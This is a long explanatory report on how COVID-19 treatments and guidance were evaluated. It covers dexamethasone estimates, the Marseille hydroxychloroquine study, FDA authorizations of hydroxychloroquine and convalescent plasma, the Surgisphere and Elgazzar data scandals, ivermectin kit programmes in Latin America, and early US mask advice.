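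### The inquiry's verdict and the count of lives saved

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett described the identification of an effective drug as one of the "success stories of the pandemic" and dexamethasone as arguably its most important treatment. The inquiry also praised RECOVERY for showing that other treatments, including hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, did not work, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Rapid development of Oxford COVID vaccine and set-up of RECOVERY trial praised* (2026). It credited preparation as well as speed, because RECOVERY had drawn on one of eight studies that the government's research funder had commissioned after the 2009 flu pandemic and then put into hibernation.

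Hallett repeated an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. The estimate first appeared in NHS England's *COVID treatment developed in the NHS saves a million lives* (2021). It was based on a projection made in July 2020 by Águas, Mahdi and colleagues, including Horby and Landray, and published in *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19* (2021). Águas and colleagues assumed that about 7% of the UK population would catch the virus between July and December, used French data to estimate how many of them would enter hospital and how many would die, and then reduced the deaths by the percentages found in RECOVERY. They projected that the drug would save 12,000 lives in the UK over six months, with a range of 4,250 to 27,000, and 650,000 worldwide, or 390,000 if it did nothing for patients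 who could not get oxygen.

NHS England extended the calculation to March 2021 and published the totals with little explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to estimate of lives saved in the UK and globally* (2021), the statistician Kevin McConway called the numbers "inappropriately precise". He pointed out that the press release gave an upper limit of 1.4 million for the worldwide total but no lower limit, and that the model did not account for the uncertainty in RECOVERY's results. In the *First Witness Statement of Gareth Arthur* (2024), NHS England told the inquiry that the figures were "roughly estimated".

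The UK figure is probably too high. Knowlson and Torgerson's method gives about 37 lives saved per 1,000 admissions. NHS England counted 380,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 by March 2021, including everyone treated in the first wave, before the trial's results came out. If all of them had benefited at that rate, dexamethasone would have saved about 14,000 lives in England, or perhaps 17,000 across the UK. Excluding first-wave patients and eligible patients who never got the drug would lower the total further.

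## US authorizations of hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from COVID-19, which contains their antibodies. Both treatments were already in wide use in the United States, where the FDA had authorized them without a randomized trial showing that they worked. In RECOVERY, neither reduced deaths among hospital patients.

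### The Marseille study

The best-known evidence for hydroxychloroquine came from Didier Raoult's infectious disease institute in Marseille. *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020) compared 26 patients given the drug with 16 who did not take it. Some of the 16 were Marseille patients who had refused the drug or could not safely take it, and the rest were in other hospitals in southern France. The study did not assign patients to the two groups at random. Its main outcome was whether a nasal swab still tested positive on the sixth day, which may not track whether patients recover.

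On day 6, 14 of 20 treated patients tested negative, compared with 2 of 16 untreated ones. The team had started with 26 treated patients but left out six who had stopped treatment early: three went to intensive care, one died, one left hospital and one felt sick from the drug. It kept all 16 untreated patients, so only the treated group lost its worst cases.

| Way of counting | Treated | Untreated |
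|---|---|---|
| Negative on day 6, six patients left out (as published) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Negative, using the last swab for the six | 16 of 26 (62%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Negative, counting the six as failures | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Went to intensive care or died | 4 of 26 (15%) | None reported |

Leaving out the six raised the success rate from 54% to 70%, if a patient who stops treatment counts as a failure. That doesn't explain the whole gap between the treated and untreated groups, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as 54% against 12.5% only about once in 100 times. The four treated patients who got much worse (last row) are a bigger problem for the study, because the published analysis included none of them. With so few patients, this could easily be bad luck, and the team did not report clinical outcomes for the untreated group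 in any detail. Still, nobody could conclude from these numbers that the drug made people better.

The rest of the gap may have come from the comparison group. Hospitals outside Marseille mostly swabbed patients every other day, and the team filled in a missing result as positive if the swabs before and after it were positive. Valérie Giordanengo, a co-author of the paper, later told the journal that she believed the laboratories in Marseille and Nice had not run or interpreted their tests in the same way. If so, some of the drug's apparent effect came from a difference between laboratories.

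The evidence for adding azithromycin was weaker still. Six of the treated patients also received it, and all six tested negative on day 6, but one tested positive again two days later. Even six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%. Gautret and colleagues had calculated that the study needed 48 patients, yet they recommended the combination for COVID-19 patients.

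### One day at the journal

Gautret and colleagues submitted their hydroxychloroquine paper to the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* on 16 March 2020, according to Science Chronicle's *Journal finally retracts the discredited hydroxychloroquine paper* (2025). Copies they circulated carried the words "In Press 17 March 2020". The paper also spread through Google Drive and appeared on medRxiv, so it was a preprint and a peer-reviewed article at almost the same time. The journal's editor-in-chief was a co-author and left the review to a colleague.

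The reported dates conflict. One author later told the journal that the first patient had joined on 6 March. For every patient to have six days of follow-up before submission on 16 March, all must have joined by 10 March, yet the abstract gives 16 March as the end of recruitment. The journal's retraction notice gives the submission date as 20 March, which would allow more time, but that cannot be right if the paper was in press on 17 March.

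A referee given a week would probably have objected to the six missing patients, since the paper listed them and what had happened to them. Outside readers did object to them. Trial statisticians began a public review while the paper was still circulating privately, and by early April the society behind the journal had said the paper "does not meet the Society's expected standard", as the Pulitzer Center reported. But the society left the paper in place.

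The journal retracted *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (2020) on 17 December 2024, after Costagliola et al. (2024), a group of researchers mostly based in France, asked it to. Accounts written before then describe the study as flawed but not retracted. The retraction notice is mainly about ethics. The journal could not confirm that the team had obtained ethical approval before enrolling patients, and it thought patients should have given specific consent to azithromycin. Three authors had asked to have their names removed, and five disputed the retraction. The notice does not list the six dropped patients among the grounds for retraction. By January 2026 the paper had nearly 3,200 citations, the second most of any retracted article, according to Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026).

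### The authorization of 28 March

President Trump said at a press conference on 19 March that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, stood beside him and called for clinical trials first. Two days later Trump cited the French study on Twitter and demanded that doctors start using the drugs immediately. The FDA issued its authorization a week after that.

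The FDA acknowledged in its letter that it had only "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The evidence consisted of laboratory experiments in which the drug acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients with an unspecified comparison group, and the French study. The agency also noted that several countries already recommended the drug, but this added little because those countries were relying on the same sort of data. According to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA’s authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020), an internal FDA review released after a lawsuit described the data as "minimal" and did not explain how the agency had decided that the likely benefits outweighed the risks.

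The FDA's authorization of hydroxychloroquine was narrower than the publicity suggested. American doctors could already prescribe the drug for any condition, because the FDA had approved it for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The authorization covered only distribution from the national stockpile to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Lauerman (2020) reported in *Malaria drug Trump touted as coronavirus treatment* that the government had just accepted 30 million doses from the manufacturer Sandoz.

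Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that formally requested the authorization, later filed a whistleblower complaint about political interference. Pink Sheet's *Republicans Favor Regulatory ‘Leeway’ On Drug Use During Emergencies, Bright Hearing Shows* links to an account of that complaint. Bright alleged that Hahn had wanted to send the drug to pharmacies nationwide, and that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, had steered the authorization through as a compromise to limit the drug's use. If he was right, FDA officials accepted a weak case for authorization to prevent wider distribution. The public could not have known this and heard only that the FDA had backed the drug.

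The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, published emails that show how informal some of the lobbying was. On the morning of 28 March, the television presenter Mehmet Oz wrote to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, to promote the French results. She forwarded his message to Hahn within the hour, adding "We should talk." The FDA issued the authorization that day. Despite the timing, the email is unlikely to have been decisive, because the paperwork was presumably well advanced by then.

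The panel found much better evidence of pressure exerted later in the year. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, repeatedly pushed Hahn to restore the authorization after the FDA withdrew it, and Hahn told the panel that this pressure was inappropriate. Steven Hatfill, who worked for Navarro, drafted a new application and arranged for a Detroit hospital group to submit it in July without mentioning the White House. The FDA rejected it in August. The agency had resisted a more determined campaign than the one it faced in March, probably in part because it could now cite a large randomized trial.

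### Why the FDA changed its mind

One of the FDA's four main reasons for revoking hydroxychloroquine's authorization on 15 June was that its pharmacologists had found a flaw in the original argument from laboratory work. Published papers had compared the high level of drug that builds up in lung tissue with the level needed to stop the virus in a dish. They should have used the level of free drug outside the cells, which was far too low at the authorized doses. Doses large enough to affect the virus would have been toxic.

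Other researchers had also failed to reproduce the French swab results consistently. The best study was a randomized trial of 150 patients in China, which found no difference in how soon patients tested negative. Five of the eight studies the FDA listed on this question were medRxiv preprints. The agency therefore used more unreviewed work to withdraw the authorization than to grant it. Its third reason was that American treatment guidelines by then advised against using the drug outside trials.

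The most persuasive evidence against hydroxychloroquine came from the RECOVERY trial. In the preliminary figures, 25.7% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 23.5% on usual care. The full results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that autumn, showed 421 deaths among 1,561 patients on the drug (27.0%) and 790 among 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The rate ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. Patients on the drug also took longer to leave hospital.

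Supporters of hydroxychloroquine correctly objected that RECOVERY had used much higher doses than American hospitals did. A high dose could in principle hide a benefit by causing harm. But an American trial, ORCHID, tested a lower dose against a placebo in 479 hospital patients, and 10.4% died on the drug compared with 10.6% on the placebo. ORCHID was too small to be conclusive on its own, but its results don't suggest that a lower dose would have worked.

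The FDA had also received reports of 109 serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, 25 of them fatal. Sixty-nine percent of these patients had also taken azithromycin, the other drug in the French combination. These reports cannot show how often the drugs caused harm, because nobody knew how many people had taken them and some of the patients would have died anyway.

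### The Surgisphere paper

The most alarming evidence against hydroxychloroquine, a *Lancet* paper published on 22 May by Mandeep Mehra and colleagues, turned out to be worthless. The paper described 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It linked the drug to about a third more deaths after adjusting for differences between patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by co-author Sapan Desai.

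The World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international treatment trial, within days. The RECOVERY trial continued because its data monitoring committee, which could compare deaths between the trial's own randomized groups, saw no reason to stop.

Outside readers soon noticed that the paper attributed more deaths to Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere said it had assigned a hospital to the wrong continent, and the journal issued a correction. The statistician James Watson organized an open letter, signed by more than 100 researchers, that questioned the data and asked which hospitals had supplied them. Mehra and two other authors then commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three retracted the paper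 in the first week of June, a day or so after WHO resumed its trial.

No outsider ever verified the records, and researchers widely believe they were fabricated. The company's name was also on an influential preprint about ivermectin, another proposed treatment. *The Lancet*'s referees had approved the hydroxychloroquine paper without seeing the patient data, and three of its four authors had not seen the data either. More rounds of ordinary review would probably not have helped. The critics succeeded by comparing the paper's totals with public death counts, which referees could have done but are not usually expected to do. *The Lancet* later required more than one author to confirm that they had checked the underlying data.

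The episode did not determine American policy. FDA reviewers had also examined 11 other observational studies of hydroxychloroquine and judged them too weak to show whether it was effective or safe. But the episode interrupted WHO's recruitment for about ten days and gave the drug's supporters a lasting reason to distrust negative results, including sound ones.

### Plasma and the Mayo Clinic preprint

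Doctors had used plasma from recovered patients against infections for a century, and it was reasonable to hope it would work against COVID-19. In April 2020 the FDA backed a national programme, run by the Mayo Clinic, that let hospitals give plasma to patients outside clinical trials. The programme was meant to provide access and monitor safety, so everyone enrolled was supposed to get plasma.

Michael Joyner and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic posted a preprint on 12 August 2020 covering 35,322 COVID-19 patients who had received convalescent plasma. They had no untreated group, so they compared patients treated early with those treated later. Among patients who received plasma within three days of diagnosis, 8.7% died within a week, compared with 11.9% of those who received it later. This was weak evidence because the patients treated later may have been sicker.

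Joyner and colleagues also measured antibodies in the plasma given to about 3,000 of the patients. Within a week, 13.7% of those given low-antibody plasma had died, compared with 11.6% of those given medium and 8.9% of those given high. This was better evidence, because doctors generally had not known the antibody level when they chose the plasma. But it could show only that some plasma was better than other plasma, not that any of it was better than none.

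Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the data were insufficient for an authorization. Hahn told the House panel he had heard that Trump was dismayed by the delay. On 22 August Trump accused the FDA of being part of a "deep state" that was holding back treatments. The agency authorized plasma the next day, the day before the Republican National Convention began.

### Thirty-five lives in a hundred

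At the White House announcement Hahn said that, if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. The figure came from the comparison of high-antibody and low-antibody plasma:

- Deaths fell from 13.7 per 100 patients to 8.9 per 100.
- The absolute reduction was 13.7 − 8.9 = 4.8 deaths per 100 patients.
- The relative reduction was 4.8 ÷ 13.7 = 0.35, or 35%.

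Hahn had treated the relative reduction as an absolute one, which overstated the benefit about sevenfold. His claim could not have been true, because fewer than 14 in 100 patients had died even in the group with the highest death rate. The correct figure of about five lives per 100 was not an estimate of plasma's effect either, because both groups had received it.

A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting risk. Dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about the same proportion, which saved about 12 lives per 100 patients because their risk of death was so high.

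Hahn accepted the criticism the next day and apologized. The FDA's preparation for the event seems to have contributed to the mistake. The panel found that Emily Miller, the agency's chief spokeswoman, had advised Hahn to "[m]essage positive always". Hahn dismissed her shortly afterwards, according to The Hill's *House COVID-19 panel seeks interview with former Trump FDA leader Hahn*. The panel found no correction from Trump or Alex Azar, the health secretary, who had also spoken at the event.

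RECOVERY then tested plasma against usual care in 11,558 patients. In each group, 24% died within 28 days. The rate ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.07, which leaves room for at most a small benefit. The trial stopped recruiting for the comparison on 15 January 2021. Two days earlier, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the Mayo team's antibody analysis, which again reported fewer deaths with high-antibody plasma. Referees at even one of the world's most selective medical journals can ask for better adjustments and more cautious wording, but the analysis still could not show whether plasma was better than no plasma, because the programme had enrolled no untreated patients.

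Plasma did help some patients. In a later American trial, 1,181 people who were ill but not in hospital received either high-antibody plasma or ordinary plasma, mostly within eight days of their first symptoms. Of those given high-antibody plasma, 2.9% later needed hospital care, compared with 6.3% of the others. The 2020 authorization, however, was for hospital patients, most of whom were probably too far into the illness to benefit. By the end of 2021 the FDA had restricted its authorization to high-antibody plasma for patients with weakened immune systems.

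### What early use cost

Hydroxychloroquine may well have killed some patients, but there is no reliable count of those it harmed. Cathrine Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 randomized trials with about 10,000 patients and found that the odds of death were 11% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval of 2% to 20%. Most of the weight in that result came from the RECOVERY and Solidarity trials, which used high doses. Alexiane Pradelle and colleagues applied the 11% figure to hospital patients in six countries and estimated that the drug had killed about 17,000 people. A journal published their paper after peer review in 2024 but retracted it the same year, partly because the Belgian data were unreliable.

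The effect on supply is clearer. Hydroxychloroquine prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% in March 2020, according to the House panel, mostly before the authorization. The FDA acknowledged that this demand had made it harder for lupus and arthritis patients to get a drug they depended on, and for researchers to get enough for trials. It treated the shortage as part of the background to releasing the stockpile. That was fair, since the extra doses could have eased the shortage, but the authorization also gave doctors another reason to prescribe the drug.

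The government learned very little from the authorization. In its March letter, the FDA left the reporting of patients' outcomes to a system that might be set up later. Few reports arrived, and 42% of them did not record the patient's sex.

Early use also competes with trials for patients. In spring 2020, *The BMJ* reported a warning that people become reluctant to be randomized once a drug is widely used, because they assume it must work. British doctors faced less of this problem because officials had steered patients towards the RECOVERY trial from the start. In the United States, more than 70,000 patients had received plasma through the Mayo programme by the time of the authorization. RECOVERY later established whether plasma helped hospital patients, using about a sixth of that number.

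## Ivermectin in national treatment policy

Ivermectin is a cheap drug used to treat parasitic worms in people and livestock. During 2020, national or local authorities in eight Latin American countries began handing it out in COVID-19 treatment kits. *Quality of clinical evidence and political justifications of ivermectin mass distribution* (Requejo Domínguez, Mino-León and Wirtz, 2023) compared the dates of those decisions with the dates of the evidence. By the end of July, when Honduras, Peru and Panama were already distributing kits, no journal had published a randomized trial of ivermectin for COVID-19.

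### The laboratory result

Governments did have an experiment from Melbourne. In early April 2020, Leon Caly and colleagues reported that ivermectin stopped the virus multiplying in monkey kidney cells. At a concentration of 5 micromolar, viral RNA fell about 5,000-fold in 48 hours. The team estimated that half that concentration would halve the virus's growth.

*Ivermectin and COVID-19* (Chaccour, Hammann et al., 2020) converted these figures into the units used for drug levels in blood. The experiment used 4,370 nanograms per millilitre. The usual dose for river blindness produces a peak blood level of about 44, a hundredth as much. Volunteers had safely taken doses about ten times larger, but these produced a peak of only about 250, roughly a ninth of the concentration needed to halve the virus's growth.

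Blood levels may understate how much ivermectin reaches the lungs, since animals had shown up to three times as much in the lungs as in the blood. Two of the Melbourne scientists argued in *Ivermectin as a Broad-Spectrum Host-Directed Antiviral* that the lungs could probably reach ten times the effective concentration. But the models cited in *Antiviral Activity of Repurposing Ivermectin* predict lung levels from a quarter of the effective concentration to more than 20 times it, which is too wide a range to be much use to a health ministry.

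Chaccour and Hammann's team thought the result justified rapid controlled trials but not use outside trials. They published this advice on 16 April, three weeks before Peru adopted the drug.

### Peru and the Surgisphere preprint

By then a preprint was circulating that seemed to show that ivermectin saved lives. It had appeared on SSRN on 6 April and used data from Surgisphere, the company that also supplied the data for the hydroxychloroquine paper that *The Lancet* later retracted. Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan malaria researcher working in Spain, read the preprint that morning, according to the Pulitzer Center. He was running an ivermectin trial in Mozambique and Tanzania, so he had been following African case counts closely.

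The preprint covered 1,970 patients with lung injury who were on ventilators and were treated up to 1 March. Fifty-two had received ivermectin, three of them in Africa. In *Ivermectin and COVID-19*, a blog post for their Barcelona research institute, Chaccour, Brew and García-Basteiro (2020) pointed out that Africa had confirmed only two cases by that date. They wrote to the preprint's authors, whose answers did not resolve the discrepancy.

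A second version replaced the first by 19 April. It extended the study period by a month, and the number of patients on ivermectin rose from 52 to 704. The authors said they had matched each treated patient exactly to an untreated one on age, sex, race, a list of illnesses, severity and other drugs. They reported that 1.4% of treated patients died, compared with 8.5% of untreated patients. The paper's text did not agree with its graph. Chaccour and his co-authors also thought the share of untreated patients who needed a ventilator, 21%, looked high, because only 9% of Spain's hospital patients had gone into intensive care.

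A white paper urging Peru's government to adopt ivermectin cited the preprint. According to Watson, the drug became national policy a week later. Offord, in *Surgisphere Sows Confusion About Another Unproven COVID-19 Drug*, dates the ministerial resolution to 8 May. The ministry told doctors that most of its expert group favoured the drug "even when the level of evidence is low", let them decide whether to prescribe it and asked them to obtain patients' informed consent.

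The preprint's influence is hard to judge. Chaccour and his co-authors thought that Latin American policies were based largely on it, but a later briefing by their institute, ISGlobal, also listed the laboratory result and local doctors' experience with the drug. Of the three, the preprint was probably the only one that appeared to show fewer deaths in a large group of patients. But Peru kept its policy after the preprint disappeared from SSRN around the end of May. Either the policy had never depended on the preprint, or nobody in government went back to check it. SSRN left no public explanation of the disappearance that might have prompted officials to check, and Watson could find the text only on Chaccour's blog.

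In June 2020 the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, warned against using ivermectin for COVID-19. The next month Peru's social security system gave out more than 100,000 kits containing the drug. Peru's health ministry withdrew its recommendation of ivermectin for hospital patients on 12 October, and in March 2021 the government announced the end of kit distribution.

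Patricia García, a former health minister, said in an account republished by MediaWell that pharmacies had run out of ivermectin, a black market had followed and people had then turned to veterinary versions. She told *Nature*, in remarks quoted in *Did Use Of Ivermectin In Latin America Sabotage Clinical Trials*, that about eight in ten volunteers for a trial of the drug she was trying to run had already taken it and could not join. Peru's policy thus made it harder to test whether ivermectin worked.

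Bolivia went further, and its health authorities had distributed 350,000 doses of ivermectin in the city of Trinidad by late May 2020. In August its president, Jeanine Áñez, said the drugs in the kits were very important for keeping the disease from getting worse. The first randomized trial of ivermectin for COVID-19 appeared online that month, and its results were unfavourable.

### The Elgazzar trial

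On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square that seemed to supply the missing evidence. They described a randomized trial with 400 patients and 200 other participants, who had joined to test whether the drug prevented infection. They reported that 2 of the 200 patients on ivermectin had died, compared with 24 of the 200 on standard care. This was a reduction in deaths of about 92%, far more than dexamethasone had achieved.

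Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed that the preprint's introduction seemed to be copied from other texts with a few words swapped. "Severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". The preprint linked to a data file that required a $9-a-month subscription and a password. Lawrence paid for the subscription and guessed the password, which was 1234.

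He described what he found in Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* The paper gave the trial's start date as 8 June 2020, but almost half of the patients who died had died before then. Four of the dead were 51-year-old men with nearly the same initials, the same haemoglobin level and the same dates of diagnosis and death. The paper reported four deaths among patients with milder disease on standard care, but the data file contained none.

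Lawrence sent the file to Nick Brown, a specialist in finding errors in data. Brown's *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021) identifies about 79 of the 200 comparison patients as apparent copies of others, some with one or two values altered. The copies repeat a misspelling of "cough" as "coguh". The file also lists one patient as leaving hospital on 31 June, a date that does not exist. Brown concluded that the file could not be a true record of the trial. Elgazzar's team did not answer Grftr News' questions before publication.

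Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, a day after Lawrence's publication contacted it. The preprint had therefore stayed up for eight months almost entirely because no one had checked its data. The authors had linked to the data file in late December, but server staff do not audit data, and most researchers who cited the trial seem to have taken its summary figures on trust. Some warning signs were visible without the file. Kyle Sheldrick, a Sydney doctor, found standard deviations in the paper's tables that were mathematically impossible given the ranges printed beside them. In January, South Africa's health department had judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because of missing detail, not suspected fraud.

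The withdrawal notice initially mentioned only "ethical concerns". A month later Mario Cruciani and colleagues submitted a review of ivermectin that still included the trial. They explained in a *Correction* that they had not heard about the withdrawal.

### How one trial moved the averages

Few governments cited Elgazzar directly, but the trial also reached policy debates through meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, and colleagues published one in July 2021 that included Elgazzar and found 56% fewer deaths on ivermectin. When Elgazzar's withdrawal became known, they agreed to retract the paper and redo the analysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021).

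Hill and colleagues' revised *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) sorted the trials by quality. The Elgazzar trial by itself gave a risk ratio for death of 0.08 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). The trials at low risk of bias gave 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66), which is no clear effect in either direction.

Pooling those two results with the usual weighting by precision gives Elgazzar only about an eighth of the weight, because it recorded few deaths. Yet the combined risk ratio is 0.70, a 30% reduction in deaths, compared with 4% in the other result alone. Many meta-analysts use a method that allows for real differences between trials, which evens out the weights and would give Elgazzar even more influence here.

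The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz reran two favourable meta-analyses without Elgazzar and found a much smaller effect, which vanished when he also dropped another poor trial. A group of American doctors who promoted ivermectin reported that removing Elgazzar had hardly changed their own review's results. But they had also added data from three other studies without declaring it, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. A journal later attached expressions of concern to that review and another favourable one, as Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) reported.

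Officials could have avoided the error without detecting the fraud. In March 2021, more than three months before the withdrawal, WHO recommended using ivermectin for COVID-19 only in clinical trials. Its panel's pooled figures, from seven trials with 1,419 patients, suggested that the drug cut the odds of death by about 80%, but the panel rated that evidence as very low in certainty because the trials were weak and had recorded few deaths. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published Hill's paper, recalled in a blog for NEJM (2022) that early in 2021 he had thought the data looked stronger than hydroxychloroquine's ever had, but not strong enough to change practice.

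Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz, Brown, Sheldrick and James Heathers proposed a stricter rule in *Nature Medicine*, under which anyone pooling trials of a COVID-19 treatment would ask each team for its anonymized patient records, check them and leave out any trial that did not supply them. In the text reproduced by Medical Brief, they acknowledged that this would overturn a practice that researchers had accepted for decades. The rule would have caught the Elgazzar trial, whose records Brown discredited within a few hours. It also fits John Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia*, where he found far more false data when he had individual records.

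The published reply, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the existing method. A strict rule against summary data could have delayed a sound recommendation in 2020, when WHO pooled the steroid trials using summary tables supplied by the trial teams. Sheldrick himself told Watson that getting data was the hardest part of his work, because researchers who ignored a request faced no consequences. A reasonable compromise would be to require records from any trial whose removal would change the overall result.

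### Mexico City

In late December 2020, Mexico City began giving ivermectin kits to people with mild or moderate COVID-19. In January, its health minister cited 29 studies in support. Requejo Domínguez and colleagues found that journals had published seven randomized trials by then, all at risk of bias. Three had favourable results, and one of those was later retracted.

Reported numbers of kits differ widely. *The BMJ* reported nearly 200,000, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Mexico City gave ivermectin kits to people with covid in “unethical” experiment*. Requejo Domínguez and colleagues give 465,345 for nine days in December alone, which looks too high if every kit went to an infected person.

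City and social security officials then evaluated the programme themselves. In *Ivermectin and the odds of hospitalization due to COVID-19*, a preprint on the social science server SocArXiv, Merino, Borja and colleagues (2021) reported that people who received a kit were 52% to 76% less likely to be hospitalised. José Merino, who ran the city's digital agency, said on Twitter that being able to validate the policy was great news.

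The study compared people who had received kits with similar people who had not, partly from different periods of the epidemic. This is a serious weakness, because admissions depend on how full the hospitals are as well as on how ill people become. The officials tried to adjust for this, but the kits also came with money and medical advice by telephone, and no adjustment could fully separate the drug's effect from the effects of everything else that had changed.

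SocArXiv removed the paper in February 2022, after more than 11,000 downloads, the first time it had withdrawn a paper on its own initiative. *On withdrawing “Ivermectin and the odds of hospitalization due to COVID-19”* (Cohen, 2022) gives the steering committee's reasons: the removed paper promoted an unproven treatment, helped justify a programme that apparently lacked proper consent, fell outside the server's subject area and did not properly disclose the authors' conflicts of interest.

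Six of the seven authors replied in a *Letter to Philip N. Cohen* (2022), calling the removal "colonialist" and demanding his resignation. They argued that they had evaluated a policy after the event and had not run a clinical trial. They also said that most social science, including Cohen's, is observational. That is true, but most social scientists are not evaluating a medical programme that they run. They defended the original decision by citing positive results from Peru and India, using other governments' weakly supported policies as evidence.

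The withdrawal had limited practical effect. A copy of the paper, *Ivermectina y la probabilidad de hospitalización por COVID-19*, was on the city health ministry's website, which the preprint server did not control. The city stopped distributing the kits in early 2022.

### The large trials

Three large research programmes tested ivermectin in people who were ill at home, the group the kits were meant for. In the table, a recovery ratio above 1 means faster recovery on ivermectin. The ranges are 95% intervals, which are calculated slightly differently from ordinary confidence intervals but can be read in much the same way.

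| Trial | Patients | Daily dose per kg of body weight | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil | 1,358 at high risk, ivermectin or placebo | 400 micrograms for 3 days | Hospital admission or long emergency stay: 14.7% against 16.3%, risk ratio 0.90 (0.70–1.16) |
| ACTIV-6, US, first dose | 1,591, ivermectin or placebo | 400 micrograms for 3 days | Recovery ratio 1.07 (0.96–1.17) |
| ACTIV-6, US, higher dose | 1,206, ivermectin or placebo | 600 micrograms for 6 days | Recovery ratio 1.02 (0.92–1.13) |
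| PRINCIPLE, UK | 5,413, ivermectin or usual care | 300–400 micrograms for 3 days | Recovery ratio 1.15 (1.07–1.23) |

PRINCIPLE is the one trial that defenders of ivermectin can fairly cite, since patients on the drug reported recovering about two days sooner. But it had no placebo, so patients knew what they were taking when they reported their recovery. The two ACTIV-6 comparisons had placebos and found little or no difference. PRINCIPLE's investigators had also decided in advance that a ratio below 1.2 would be too small to matter. The trial found no difference in hospital admissions and deaths, the outcome that governments had hoped to improve.

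Defenders of ivermectin objected that the early trials had used too little of the drug for too short a time, as *Results of a systematic review and meta-analysis of early studies on ivermectin* argued. The second ACTIV-6 comparison tested this directly, as Breindel (2026) points out in *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*. It gave patients three times the total dose of the first and found no benefit. Defenders could still call for a higher dose, but the Melbourne concentrations were so far above normal blood levels that this argument also implies that the kits could not have worked.

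The objection about timing is stronger. TOGETHER and ACTIV-6 accepted patients up to seven days after their first symptoms, while the main trials of the antiviral pills Paxlovid and molnupiravir set a limit of five days. Antivirals tend to work best early, so late treatment could have hidden a modest effect. However, TOGETHER's patients who started within three days of symptoms did not clearly benefit either. The kits also could not have reached everyone that early, since many people got one only after falling ill and testing positive.

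Some defenders also dispute how reviewers choose trials. An article published by the Cato Institute (2026) criticized a 2022 review by Cochrane, a network known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, for being too selective while still including poor studies. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covered far more trials, pooling 40 randomized trials with 23,243 participants. The risk ratio for death was 0.94 among hospital patients (0.74 to 1.20) and 0.88 among outpatients (0.55 to 1.42), and higher doses did no better. These intervals are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one close to what Elgazzar reported. The evidence on preventing infection is much more limited, with only four trials and an interval from 0.12 to 1.20.

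Ivermectin may have produced some of the early favourable results by killing a parasitic worm rather than by acting on the virus. Steroids given for COVID-19, such as dexamethasone, can turn a mild infection with the threadworm *Strongyloides* into a fatal one, and ivermectin kills the worm. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19*, an analysis of 12 trials with 3,901 patients, found that the drug's apparent effect on deaths depended on how common the worm was locally, with no evidence of fewer deaths where it was rare.

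## Mask guidance and the studies behind it

Researchers could test ivermectin against a placebo, but people in a mask trial know whether they are wearing a mask. A mask may mostly protect people other than the wearer, so a trial that follows only wearers can miss much of the benefit. In early 2020 officials had no trials of masks against COVID-19. The CDC changed its advice three times in the next 16 months.

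### Why officials first advised against masks

CDC's *Healthcare Supply of Personal Protective Equipment* reported that by 25 February 2020 manufacturers were receiving up to ten times their normal orders for masks, and that distributors' shortages would probably last three or four months. CDC recommended masks for patients and health workers but not for the general public. On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying them, 10News (2020) reported. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" and that health workers needed them.

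Those statements are compatible, since a trained nurse beside a coughing patient has more to gain from a mask than a shopper does. But Adams overstated the evidence. Jingyi Xiao and colleagues pooled ten randomized trials of masks against influenza and found a risk ratio of 0.78, with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 1.20, so the results were consistent with masks roughly halving infections or raising them by a fifth. Adams would have done better to cite only the shortage, which was reason enough to keep masks for hospitals.

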